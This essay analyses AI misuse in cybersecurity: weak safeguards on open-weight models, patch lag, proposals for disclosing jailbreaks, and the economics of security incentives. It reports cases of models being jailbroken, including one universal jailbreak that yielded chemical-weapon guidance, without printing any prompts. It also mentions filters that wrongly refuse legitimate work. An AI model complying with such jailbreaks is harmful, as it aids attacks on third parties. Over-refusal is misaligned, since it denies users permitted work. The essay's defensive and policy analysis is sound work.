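The open-weight models' safeguards provided little resistance in AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop attacks, but that it seemed potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

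Training downloadable models to refuse misuse more reliably would help only a little, because anyone with the weights can often remove that training easily, and the developer can't recall copies or monitor their use.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far. An attacker may be able to offset some of a cheaper model's weakness by paying for many runs.

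Defenders benefit from the same qualities. They can run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to its developer, and nobody can withdraw it during an emergency. The suspension in June strengthened the case for keeping an open-weight model ready, even for a security team with verified access.

### Is a temporary barrier worth having?

Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos "moot". That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could reserve powerful cyber capabilities for well-meaning users. If he is right, identity checks mostly burden honest people, because attackers can use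 open-weight models instead.

The usual reply is that even a temporary delay is valuable. AISI describes the gap between hosted and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best models before attackers get equivalents without safeguards. Anthropic made a similar case when it expanded Glasswing in June. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* quotes Anthropic's forecast that similar systems could be widely available within 6 to 12 months. In October, GLM-5.3 scored only five points below Mythos Preview, which suggests that the shorter end of that range was realistic.

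How much the delay is worth depends on how quickly defenders fix what they find. If they always take h months to fix half of the remaining flaws, and an equivalent open-weight model arrives after L months, the share still unfixed is

2^(−L/h)

With the shortest and longest of AISI's recent estimates for the lag, the results are:

| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Unfixed after 4 months | Unfixed after 7 months |
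|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

The fixing times are invented, and real flaws differ in how easy they are to find and how much damage they allow. Still, the table shows why Uren and AISI can both be partly right. Three extra months make a large difference to an organisation that fixes flaws quickly, but a much smaller one to an organisation that takes a year to fix half of them.

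Restricting access also slows only attackers who depend on public models. It would not slow a government with its own strong model or a thief who copies a developer's weights.

### What happened when the gap closed

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats GLM-5.3 as a test of the warnings about Mythos. He had argued a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's capability, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, there would have been more cyber incidents but not a disaster.

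A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October", along with reports of major hacks. Lambert largely kept to his view but said he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for a period of expensive, hurried repairs. He also pointed out that a working exploit is only one part of an attack. For example, Epoch had used GLM-5.3 to build a Firefox exploit, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

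The test is less conclusive than Lambert first suggested. GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, and a month or two is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to discover and report the damage. But the October disclosures don't prove the pessimists right either, because a disclosure may mean that a defender found the flaw first, and defenders had been finding many. Claims Journal reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. People have so far rated over 33,000 of these vulnerabilities critical or high in severity.

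Those numbers are the best evidence that restricted access gave defenders a useful head start, since attackers could have exploited some of the same flaws. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of its partners. But finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes them. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts see repair as the bottleneck, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

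## The delay between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere

Patch lag is the time between a flaw becoming known and its fix reaching the computers that need it. Developers of hosted AI models should have a large advantage, because they can change a filter for every user at once. How much this helps depends on how soon they learn that someone has got past the filter, and on the range of attacks each fix blocks.

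### From discovery to installation

A software flaw usually passes through four stages:

1. **Discovery.** Someone finds the flaw.
2. **Disclosure.** The finder tells the software's maker and, sooner or later, the public.
3. **Writing the fix.** The maker corrects the code, tests it and releases a patch.
4. **Installation.** The owners of affected computers install the patch.

If an attacker finds the flaw, the second stage may not begin for months. Computers are exposed during that time, before the patch lag starts.

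### Flaws that only attackers know

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how long attackers exploited software flaws before the public learned of them. They took malicious files that Symantec's antivirus products had linked to particular flaws and searched download records from 11 million computers to see when each file first appeared. A file that appeared before the flaw it exploited was publicly known was evidence of a zero-day attack.

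The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. These figures may be too low, because the records began in February 2008 and the longest attack already appears in that month. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported, often because the malware was polymorphic, so the study can't show how common such attacks were.

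Attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. They have good reason to use a secret flaw sparingly, since every extra victim is another chance for someone to notice it.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Some of that increase may come from how Bilge and Dumitras counted attacks, because they used downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. But criminals clearly do follow announcements, since 42 per cent of the flaws that malware went on to exploit came under attack within 30 days of disclosure.

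### Whom to tell first

Publishing a flaw therefore helps attackers as well as defenders. Some researchers favour full disclosure, publishing immediately, even without a patch, to warn users and pressure the maker. Coordinated disclosure is more common. The researcher tells the maker privately and agrees to an embargo on the details, typically of a few months, so that the maker can prepare a patch first.

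Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in the United States has acted as a go-between. It accepts reports, contacts every affected company and helps arrange publication once a fix is out. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes coordinated disclosure as a compromise that researchers and companies reached only after a long struggle.

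AI is straining this system. An embargo works only if attackers can't find the flaw in the meantime. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was public, when he had only a rough idea of what it concerned. This is a single case, but it suggests that a rumour can now be enough for attackers to find a flaw before the embargo ends. The volume of reports is also a problem. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs have forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

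### Patches that nobody has installed

Software makers were often quick to write fixes even before AI could help. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs, including browsers, media players and document readers, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. For 77 per cent of the flaws, patching began within a week before or after disclosure.

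Installing the fixes took much longer. For the 54 flaws where Nappa and colleagues knew when an exploit had appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers patched by then was at most 14 per cent. Most of those exploits came from a public database and may never have been used in a real attack. But of the 13 that Symantec had detected in real attacks, 12 appeared while more than half of the computers were still vulnerable, so attackers did not need secret flaws.

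Careful organisations delay patches to test them first, because a patch can break other software. Bilge and Dumitras cite a study in which more than 10 per cent of security patches had bugs of their own. Many patches also require a restart, and a hospital or factory may have to wait weeks for a convenient time to switch a machine off. Dumitraș (2015) describes a conflict in any update system between fixing flaws quickly, so that attackers have less time to exploit them, and not breaking other software.

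Some devices never receive a patch because their makers no longer support them, and others wait while the patch passes slowly through several companies. Nappa and colleagues cite a median delay of 30 to 40 weeks for flaws in Android's kernel and device drivers, where phone makers had to pass on the fix. Companies' willingness to tolerate such delays depends largely on who bears the harm.

Owners can also be wrong about what they have patched. Half of the computers in the study had two copies of Adobe Flash, one in the browser and one inside another Adobe product, and updating the first did not update the second. Eighty of the flaws affected code that two programs shared. The patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and as many as 118 days apart. Attackers can study the first patch to learn about the flaw, so a company that patched promptly could expose the other company's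 customers.

### What automatic updates changed

Automatic updates removed the need for a decision by each owner. Nappa and colleagues compared versions of the same programs from before and after their makers introduced silent updates, which install without asking the user:

| Program | Days to patch half the vulnerable computers, manual updates | With silent updates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adobe Flash | 158 | 107 |
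| Adobe Reader | 97 | 62 |
| Firefox | 26 | 20 |
| Average of all ten programs | 41 | 27 |

Other research they cite found larger effects. Before Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default, fewer than 5 per cent of Windows Update users had every patch. Afterwards, 90 per cent did, and 80 per cent received a new patch within 24 hours.

Such results differ so much partly because studies count different copies of the software. One study found that 97 per cent of Google Chrome browsers in use had a new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues found that Chrome took 246 days to reach 90 per cent, because they also counted copies that people had installed but rarely opened. Automatic updates work very well on software that people use every day, but less well on forgotten copies and on company networks, where administrators often turn them off to test patches first.

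### The risk of updating everyone at once

Those administrators have a point, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its EDR sensor, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start up properly to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

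The CrowdStrike update contained new settings for recognising attacks, not a patch for a flaw. The company sent it out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. Cautious customers could run an older version of the sensor, but they still received the faulty file because that choice did not apply to these settings.

CrowdStrike has since moved to releasing such updates in stages. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Waiting a day before sending it to the rest would have been a short delay compared with the weeks many organisations take to install a patch. Staging helps only if someone checks the first group before the release continues.

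### Faster attacks and slower repairs

Attackers have become much faster since the study by Nappa and colleagues. Google's security researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means exploitation began before the patch came out.

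Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. The report's average time from patch to exploitation is −7 days, but an average cannot show how often exploitation comes first. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after their patches and a tenth 97 days before its patch, the average would still be −7 days. It also excludes the majority of flaws, which are never exploited.

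Organisations fixed software flaws more slowly in 2025. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled the flaws in a US government catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and that the median time to fully fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that exploited flaws were a more common way in than stolen passwords.

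Defenders were working no more slowly than before, but they had far more repairs to make. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analysed more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys, each covering one flaw on one system. The median repair still took 9 days, but the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. After 28 days, 35 per cent were still open, up from 27 per cent the year before. About 9 per cent, or 47 million, had no prospect of being closed soon. The 9-day figure is probably lower than Verizon's 43 days because an organisation may fix most of its machines quickly and still take weeks to reach the last one.

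Abbasi concludes that extra staff cannot close the gap and that repair has to become automatic. That conclusion suits Qualys, which sells products for automating repair, but the numbers do show that the workload is outgrowing human teams.

All these figures describe 2025, before models like Mythos. Kutscher did not think AI was directly responsible for that year's breaches, and attributed most of them to ordinary human and organisational failures. But *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in a single monthly release in July, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks the number of AI-prompted patches may have peaked.

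Attackers have similar help from AI. In May, SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported the first confirmed case, although the criminals' mistakes probably spoiled their plans. By autumn, such attacks were succeeding. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, cites an analysis of a campaign in which one person directed several hundred AI agents against print-management software. The agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model, exploited two flaws that had been public for four days and broke into 395 organisations, about half of them schools, in 48 countries. A company that patched in 43 days, the median Verizon reports, would have been more than five weeks too late.

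### Rushed patches and the November outages

Organisations that respond by patching faster risk outages from faulty updates, as CrowdStrike's customers did. In one week of November 2026, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and that the US government saw no sign of an attack. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the banks and the NSA linked the failures to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found.

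That explanation may not fit every case; Microsoft, for example, partly blamed a server upgrade. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) cites the research chief of Downdetector, which tracks outages, who saw "a bit of a coincidence" and an overall decline in outages. The cluster is good evidence that hurried patching causes problems of its own, though it does little to show that outages are becoming more common.

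### An exposure calculation

A simple example shows how much the last stage matters. Suppose a company releases a patch on day 0, and half of the remaining machines install it every 30 days. After t days, the share still unpatched is 2^(−t/30). An exploit appears on day 5, when 89 per cent of the machines are still vulnerable. The average exposure per machine is

∫₅^∞ 2^(−t/30) dt = (30 / ln 2) × 2^(−5/30) ≈ 39 days

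The median machine is exposed for 25 days, because half have the patch by day 30. The average is higher because a few machines stay unpatched for many months.

Changing the assumptions shows where defenders can gain the most:

| First exploit | Half of the remaining machines patched every 30 days | Every 10 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 days after the patch | 39 days | 10 days |
| 7 days before the patch | 50 days | 21 days |

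If attackers move 12 days earlier, the average rises by 11 or 12 days. Patching three times as fast cuts it by 29 days in either case.

Suppose someone gets past the filter on a hosted AI model on day 5, and the developer fixes it for all users on day 10. The exposure lasts 5 days, about an eighth of the software figure, and no forgotten machines are left unpatched.

### How much of the advantage survives

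The five-day figure holds only if the developer notices the jailbreak almost immediately. Software makers often didn't notice zero-day attacks for months, and someone who uses a jailbreak rarely and carefully could also go undetected. If a developer took 312 days to notice a jailbreak, the speed of the repair would hardly matter. A developer that monitors its own servers should notice sooner, though.

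A fix may also stop one method but leave similar ones working, as Williams-King and colleagues warn. If an attacker found eight variants one after another and each worked for five days, the total exposure would be 40 days, slightly more than in the software example. A fix that blocks a family of methods is therefore much more useful than a quick one that blocks a single prompt.

Developers disagree with outside researchers about how long such a fix takes. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, since retraining a small filter takes far less work than retraining the model. Like a hurried patch, a hurried filter update can disrupt legitimate work, as Fable 5's new classifier did. But the AI developer can reverse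 the update centrally, without sending technicians to millions of computers.

None of this helps with open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall or fix the copies that people have downloaded.

An unpatched computer mainly endangers its owner and the people whose data it holds, and the owner can end the danger by installing the patch. The possible victims of a failed filter, however, may never have used the model and can do nothing about the failure. Five days may also be long enough for an attacker to get everything they need, and a later fix does not remove the answers they already have.

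### Reporting a jailbreak

Because the repair can be quick, the delay depends largely on how soon the developer hears about the flaw. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave argue that outside researchers often have no safe way to report a jailbreak. They identify three problems.

Many developers offer no official channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from any flaw-reporting programmes they have. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe, but the form has no place to describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI gives an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

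Where channels for reporting jailbreaks exist, they usually come with strict confidentiality agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into their programmes and agree to keep their findings secret. Anthropic's terms forbid researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

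Finally, developers judge the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an interest in calling them minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a company may prefer not to acknowledge a report at all, because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one encouraging exception, a channel Anthropic opened for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after that model's suspension. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing, though Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic treats cyber reports so differently from reports about weapons.

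### Proposals for a disclosure system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- limit confidentiality agreements to the prompts and harmful answers, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other developers;
- publish the criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert;
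- accept reports all year round, on many kinds of harm;
- share data on jailbreaks and fixes with one another regularly.

They eventually want an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak by a common standard and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the researcher publish and would pay a reward from a fund that the developers finance. It would also publish how long each developer takes to fix its models, which nobody outside the companies can currently measure.

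Their evidence that the current system has gaps is fairly strong, because much of it comes from the developers' own published terms. But they have an interest in the outcome, since both look for jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments. They also do not show how many dangerous jailbreaks go unreported for lack of a channel, which would be very hard to measure.

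The software approach to disclosure applies only partly to hosted AI models. Millions of owners learn from a published software flaw that they need to install a patch, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. Publication is therefore useful mainly for warning other developers, putting pressure on slow ones and informing governments. The case for secrecy is also stronger, because a detailed account of a fixed jailbreak could help someone find a similar one that still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal addresses this by keeping the prompts confidential.

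A first version of the clearing house may already be taking shape. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. Developers do not have to respond to these reports. FLARE-AI may also receive more reports than anyone can check, as cURL's programme did, especially once people use AI to search for jailbreaks as they now do for software flaws.

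## Who pays for security and who bears the harm

Patches arrive late and safeguards stay weak partly because the people who could improve them lose little by waiting. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, illustrated the problem with cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who could almost never meet it. Banks there grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the party that could protect a system doesn't suffer when it fails.

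### Infected computers that attack other people

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to overwhelm several well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that the computers' owners had little reason to prevent this. In Anderson's version, people might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

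Suppose 10,000 infected computers do $1 million of damage to a website, or $100 per computer. Protecting them all with a $20 product that prevented the infections would cost $200,000 and save five times as much. But each owner would pay $20 and save nothing, so few would buy it. Varian wanted network operators to pay for the damage done by attack traffic they carried. They could then press their customers to install protection, or include it in the subscription.

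The externality is smaller for ransomware, which directly hurts the owner of the infected computer. But when an intruder steals customers' data from a company, the company still seldom bears the whole cost of the resulting fraud.

### Security products that buyers cannot judge

The economist George Akerlof showed how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers at first offer the average value, $2,000, but nobody will sell a good car at that price. Once buyers realise that only lemons are for sale, the price falls to $1,000.

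*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argues that software buyers have no reason to believe a vendor's claims about security, so they won't pay extra for it, and the vendor can't recover the cost of providing it. Antivirus products are especially hard to judge, because when a scanner raises no alarms, the computer may be clean or the scanner may have missed something. Criminals exploited this by selling fake antivirus programs that reported nonexistent infections and charged to remove them.

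Independent testing can help, depending on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. Under its European successor, and later the international Common Criteria, the vendor paid for the evaluation. Anderson observed that this encouraged vendors to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. He found the Common Criteria approach unsatisfactory in all of the roughly half a dozen disputed cases he had worked on, though disputed cases are not a fair sample.

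### Shipping first and fixing later

Software markets often end up with one dominant product, because people choose the system that most others use, programmers write for it, and switching becomes expensive. Reaching the market early can therefore be worth more to a vendor than making the product secure. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational in many such markets.

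A new platform also has to attract programmers, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson gives this as the reason Windows 95 and 98 came with little or no security support. On those systems, a virus, like any program the user ran, could change almost any file.

Fixing a product's security later is hard. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, so the attacker's bug is probably not among them. (Anderson puts the defender's results ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The defender does much better if one change removes a whole class of bugs, or if the security-critical part of the system is small enough to check thoroughly.

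### What cybercrime costs and what defence costs

In 2012, a group of researchers led by Anderson published the first systematic study of what cybercrime costs. They repeated it seven years later. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, estimated these yearly costs for a typical citizen:

| Cost | Dollars or euros per person |
|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud, now mostly committed online | Low hundreds |
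| Payment fraud and similar offences | Tens |
| New crimes that depend on computers | Tenths |
| Defence against payment fraud and the new computer crimes | Tens |

Policing received very little money. A University of Cambridge summary of the 2012 study put Britain's yearly spending at $1 billion on protection and clean-up, including $170 million on antivirus, and $15 million on law enforcement against cybercrime. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a talk by one of the study's researchers, lists police budgets among the things that had not changed since. It adds that criminals still don't expect to be caught, and that most are not.

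Both studies recommend spending less on antivirus and firewalls and more on catching criminals, particularly those who run services that other criminals use. Externalities help explain why this has not happened. A company has reason to buy a firewall because it protects the company itself, but little reason to pay for an arrest whose benefits are shared among thousands of potential victims.

Low losses alone don't justify cutting defences, because the defences may be what keeps losses low. Defence costs about a hundred times as much as crime if only the new computer crimes are counted, but a similar amount if payment fraud is included. *Research Redux* (Woods, 2023) points out that the data on ransomware were also out of date. They ended in 2017, shortly before ransomware claims rose into the billions of dollars.

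*Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for GovAI by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), gives a newer estimate with a different balance between losses and defence spending. It scales up surveys of British businesses and American individuals to the whole world and puts the total at about $500 billion a year: $200 billion in individuals' losses, $200 billion in businesses' losses and response costs, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. This total includes a great deal of online fraud and is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Which estimate is right matters for the claim that society spends far too much on defence, but not for the case for more policing.

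### When an attack pays

Like legitimate businesses, criminals specialise. One person writes malware, another infects computers and rents out control of them, and others sell stolen logins or code-signing certificates. A newcomer can buy all of these without knowing how to produce them.

A criminal who is in it for the money will keep attacking as long as

p × G > C

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of an attempt. Suppose someone pays $500 to send 100,000 malicious emails, or half a cent each. One in 10,000 succeeds and brings in $200. The expected gain is two cents per email, so the campaign earns $2,000 and makes a profit of $1,500. A filter that stops half of the successful emails cuts the profit to $500 but does not end the business. To do that, the filter has to stop more than three quarters of them.

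The threat of punishment adds to the cost. If a conviction is as bad for the criminal as losing $100,000, and one campaign in 1,000 leads to a conviction, the expected penalty is only $100 per campaign. If one in 50 does, the expected penalty is $2,000 and the campaign is no longer profitable. Defenders can also reduce G, for example by making it harder for criminals to collect payments.

A criminal's profit can be tiny compared with the costs to everyone else. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) found that a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control) responsible for about a third of the world's spam earned its owners around $2.7 million. Worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

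The same condition applies to people who use AI models for fraud or ransomware. A model can raise p by writing more convincing messages, and lower C by doing work that the criminal would otherwise pay for. Safeguards push C back up. If finding a working jailbreak costs $2,000, the criminal would need two email campaigns like the one above to cover it. The criminal can also choose the model that is cheapest to break, and Timm and colleagues found that this cost differed more than a hundredfold between companies.

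This does not apply to people who want to kill as many others as possible, because they are not looking for a profit. A safeguard can stop them only by demanding more money, skill or time than they have. An extra cost of $2,000 might deter a fraudster with thin margins but would hardly matter to a terrorist group with $30,000. Evidence that safeguards deter ordinary criminals is therefore of little use in judging how well they work against terrorists.

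### How much of the harm AI developers bear

When people misuse AI models, the developers may face bad publicity, lawsuits or government action, such as the controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. But the victims of a scam or a biological attack bear most of the harm, and many of them will never have dealt with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a typical market failure, and adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

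Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that a 20 per cent rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion of damage a year, enough to reach thresholds at which some AI companies say they would need further safeguards. A 2 per cent rise would add $10 billion. The data are too poor for anyone to detect such increases directly, let alone work out which company's model contributed to them.

Even when the harm falls on paying customers, developers may do too little to prevent it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot and suffer if it gives customers bad legal advice. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over its fee. Suppose further safety work would cost $6 million and save the firms $10 million. If bargaining splits the benefit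 equally, the developer would receive only $5 million in higher fees, for a net loss of $1 million. It therefore does not do the work, although the developer and the firms together would have been $4 million better off.

Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety increases investment, but that a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms pay for accidents. With misuse, the people who would benefit from better safeguards are mostly outsiders who pay no fee, so the shortfall in safety investment is probably larger.

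Safeguards also cost money and can drive away customers. Anthropic's first published filters added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model, though later ones added far less. Wrongful refusals may send customers to a rival with weaker safeguards, and a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers too. The same pressure led software companies to release products first and fix security problems later. Fixing problems after release is more realistic for a hosted model than it was for Windows, but not for an open-weight model.

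Competition matters more if public safety depends on the model with the weakest safeguards. Anderson and Moore compare security to the defence of a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of the wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. If single combat between two champions decides the outcome, it depends on the best fighter. AI misuse is closer to the first case because an attacker needs only one capable model that will help. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of maintaining strong safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 59 per cent with five developers and 35 per cent with ten. A careful developer may therefore question what its own spending on safeguards achieves.

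### A common standard for biological safeguards

Customers find it hard to compare AI safeguards, partly because developers report different things. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three of the most detailed safety reports available, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each report contained useful details that the other two left out.

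In June 2026, GovAI published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Its seven recommendations ask developers to:

- test safeguards on shared benchmarks, and report the results for each type of biological risk along with the false positive rate on harmless prompts;
- report in a standard way how easily people can get past the safeguards, and how capable the model is when they do;
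- assess each major way of offering the model separately, since an app, a cloud service and a verified-access scheme may have different safeguards;
- specify how the safeguards will become stricter as the model gives more help with biology;
- report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings;
- give vetted researchers access as models become more useful to science;
- add other forms of oversight wherever they relax restrictions for those researchers.

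Some of the tools for this already exist. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that checks whether a model both refuses dangerous requests and answers safe ones.

Most current tests cover only the model and its immediate safeguards, not access controls or monitoring after release. GovAI therefore also gives a preliminary outline of how evaluators could assess all of these together and combine the results into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker. A single level would be easy to understand, but it could hide a serious weakness, such as banned users being able to rejoin a service that has a good filter.

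A testing standard would solve only part of the lemons problem. Someone who buys a better virus scanner gets better protection, but a company that buys access to an AI model gains little from its bioweapons filter and may prefer a model that refuses less. Governments, insurers and investors have more reason to use the test results. If developers hire their own evaluators, they could look for lenient ones, as software vendors did under the Common Criteria.

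### Legal pressure in December 2026

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026) lists safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI among the subjects of the FTC's demands. A subpoena demands information and does not establish wrongdoing. Consumer protection law is better suited to cases where a company misleads its customers than to cases where its model helps a criminal harm a stranger.

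Congress has not yet passed a law on the most advanced models. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

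By 4 December, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), there were three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on externalities, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording fits a model that breaks into a computer on its own better than one that a criminal has misused.

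European duties are further along. The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice that names "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk for developers to assess and reduce. Lukosiute and colleagues think this could cover many small attacks as well as a single disaster. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the research group BISI's commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is too early to tell whether enforcement will change what developers spend.

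### Why incentives may be better than they were for software

There is some reason to expect AI developers to do better than software makers did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading developers, few enough for a government to test their models itself instead of relying on private assessors. Supervising millions of owners of infected computers would be much harder. Using a hosted model also leaves records, so investigators may be able to trace a crime to a particular model and account.

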